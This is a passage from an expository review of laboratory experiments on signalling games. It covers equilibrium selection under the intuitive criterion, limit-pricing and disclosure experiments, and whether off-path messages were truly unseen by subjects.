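Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, found the same sensitivity to payoffs in more games, including some where the less refined equilibrium isn't even sequential. When they changed the payoffs but kept the same equilibria, the less refined equilibrium was more common under some payoffs and the more refined one under others. Lin and Tan cite this experiment as evidence of cursedness, because many senders wrongly thought, even after repeated play, that receivers ignored the link between types and messages.

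Brandts and Holt concluded in 1992 that a theory of which equilibrium people reach "should be based on properties of the adjustment process". Anderson and Camerer (2000), in *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Sender-Receiver Signaling Games*, found that Brandts and Holt's own account of that process captures the direction in which subjects switch strategies but not how fast they switch. A model that combines learning about opponents with a tendency to repeat strategies that have earned high payoffs did better.

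### Limit pricing over many rounds

Cooper, Garvin and Kagel (1997) studied a longer adjustment in a version of Milgrom and Roberts's limit-pricing model, which Suehiro also reviews. An incumbent firm has high or low costs with equal probability and chooses one of seven prices. A potential rival sees the price and decides whether to enter the market. Incumbents of both types prefer no entry, and the rival wants to enter only if the probability of high costs is above about 0.78. High cost is therefore the lowest type. Three of the prices give the incumbent these payoffs:

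| Price | High cost, entry | High cost, no entry | Low cost, entry | Low cost, no entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second highest | 168 | 444 | 276 | 568 |
| Fourth highest | 132 | 408 | 352 | 628 |
| Sixth highest | −188 | −38 | 316 | 592 |

Three of the seven equilibrium outcomes pass the intuitive criterion, and all three also pass D1. In two of them, both types pool, at the fourth price in one and the fifth in the other. In the third, the low-cost type chooses the sixth price and the high-cost type chooses the second.

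Two groups of twelve subjects played 36 rounds each, and twelve of these subjects then played another 36. At first, each type of incumbent tended to choose the price that would suit it best if the rival ignored prices, which was the second price for high-cost incumbents and the fourth for low-cost ones. Rivals entered less often after the fourth price, so high-cost incumbents could earn more by imitating low-cost ones. In one group, rivals entered 73 per cent of the time after the second price and 8 per cent after the fourth, and high-cost incumbents' average payoffs from those prices were about 242 and 386. In the other group, the entry rates were 42 and 20 per cent, and the average payoffs were about 328 and 353.

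Even so, only about half of high-cost incumbents chose the fourth price in the last twelve of the 36 rounds. Clear pooling at that price took about 48 rounds, including those the experienced subjects had already played. By then, rivals had good reason to associate the second price with high costs, because mainly high-cost incumbents had chosen it. Here, experience led to something like the lowest-type belief.

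Both types also earn more by pooling at the fourth price than in either of the other outcomes that pass the criterion. This is consistent with tests that compare whole equilibria, but equally consistent with gradual adjustment, since low-cost incumbents started at that price and never had a reason to change it.

Another treatment changed only the rival's payoffs, so that entry became worthwhile under the prior and no pooling equilibrium existed. High-cost incumbents again started at the second price and later switched to the fourth to imitate the low-cost ones. Rivals began entering after the fourth price, and low-cost incumbents then moved to the sixth. In the last 12 of 72 rounds, 81 per cent of low-cost incumbents chose the sixth price, but only half of high-cost ones had gone back to the second. The separating outcome that the intuitive criterion selects was therefore still incomplete.

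*Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* studied markets where firms knew more about their value than investors did and could burn money to signal it. Equilibrium dominance, the idea behind the intuitive criterion, often predicted behaviour badly when another sequential equilibrium was better for everyone. The equilibrium that emerged seemed to depend on how much a valuable firm could earn by defecting and revealing its type. Investors based their bids mainly on the signals they had seen firms choose.

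Subjects can sometimes draw inferences from messages without long experience. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), whose work Suehiro also describes, had four groups of twelve play 18 rounds of a game about contributing to a public good. The sender knows whether the good has low, medium or high value, and the receiver sees whether the sender contributes before deciding whether to contribute too. In the only equilibrium, senders contribute unless the value is low.

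Senders with a medium value should contribute only if they expect the receiver to contribute too. In the first round, 75 per cent of them already contributed, and 69 per cent of receivers who saw a contribution also made one. Each player had only two choices, though, and both low-value and high-value senders had a choice that was best whatever the receiver did. Since senders use both messages in this equilibrium, the experiment shows that subjects can interpret an informative message, but does not show how they interpret an unexpected one.

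### Too little suspicion of silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that without repeated feedback, many receivers in a disclosure game were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information to assume the worst. They asked subjects directly about their beliefs, and receivers acted on the beliefs they stated. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average.

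The earlier disclosure game with four equally likely qualities shows why this mistake can stop unravelling. Suppose buyers would pay 2.2 for a product whose seller stays silent. Sellers of qualities 1 and 2 both prefer silence, so undisclosed products have an average quality of 1.5 and buyers overpay by an average of 0.7. The seller of quality 2 would disclose only if the price of undisclosed products fell below 2.

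Jin and colleagues can call receivers insufficiently sceptical because some senders did stay silent, so the receivers' beliefs can be compared with the true average type of those senders. A message that nobody sends has no such average. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that people are pessimistic by default, but it doesn't show what they would infer from an off-path message.

### Were the messages really off path?

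In version 2 of Brandts and Holt's job market, workers chose education 31 times in the first six rounds and 16 times in the last six, although education is off path in the equilibrium that play approached. Suehiro argues that employers' later beliefs about education probably reflect those early observations. These beliefs are therefore based at least partly on experience, unlike those in the theory, which concern something the employer has never seen.

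Suehiro concludes that the experiment doesn't refute the intuitive criterion. The criterion concerns players who expect a particular equilibrium and ask what a deviation from it would mean, and subjects who adjust to the responses they get may never ask that question. This is a fair defence of the criterion's logic, but it doesn't help anyone predict behaviour with it. Employers in real job markets have also met workers with unusual levels of education, so they too may respond from experience rather than ask what a deviation means.

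The results are not a clean test of learning theory either. Fudenberg and He's prediction that receivers learn to rule out equilibrium-dominated types applies to patient, long-lived senders. Twelve rounds gave senders little time to experiment, and with only 31 educated workers across two groups of twelve subjects, each employer saw just one to three on average.

Experimenters can avoid off-path messages by adding noise, so that every observation is possible under any behaviour. Jeitschko and Normann (2011) compared signalling games with and without noise, and subjects behaved closer to equilibrium with it. The noisy game had a single equilibrium, which may have made it easier to find. The result suggests that ordinary signalling games are difficult partly because they have several equilibria to choose between, but it can't show what receivers would believe after a message they had thought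 impossible.

Banks and colleagues proposed measuring beliefs directly and asking subjects to plan a response to every possible message, which would produce data even for messages that nobody sends. The timing would still matter. Before the first round, subjects have no experience to bias their beliefs, but they also have no shared expectation that would make one message more surprising than another. By the time they have such an expectation, they have usually seen some of the messages it rules out.
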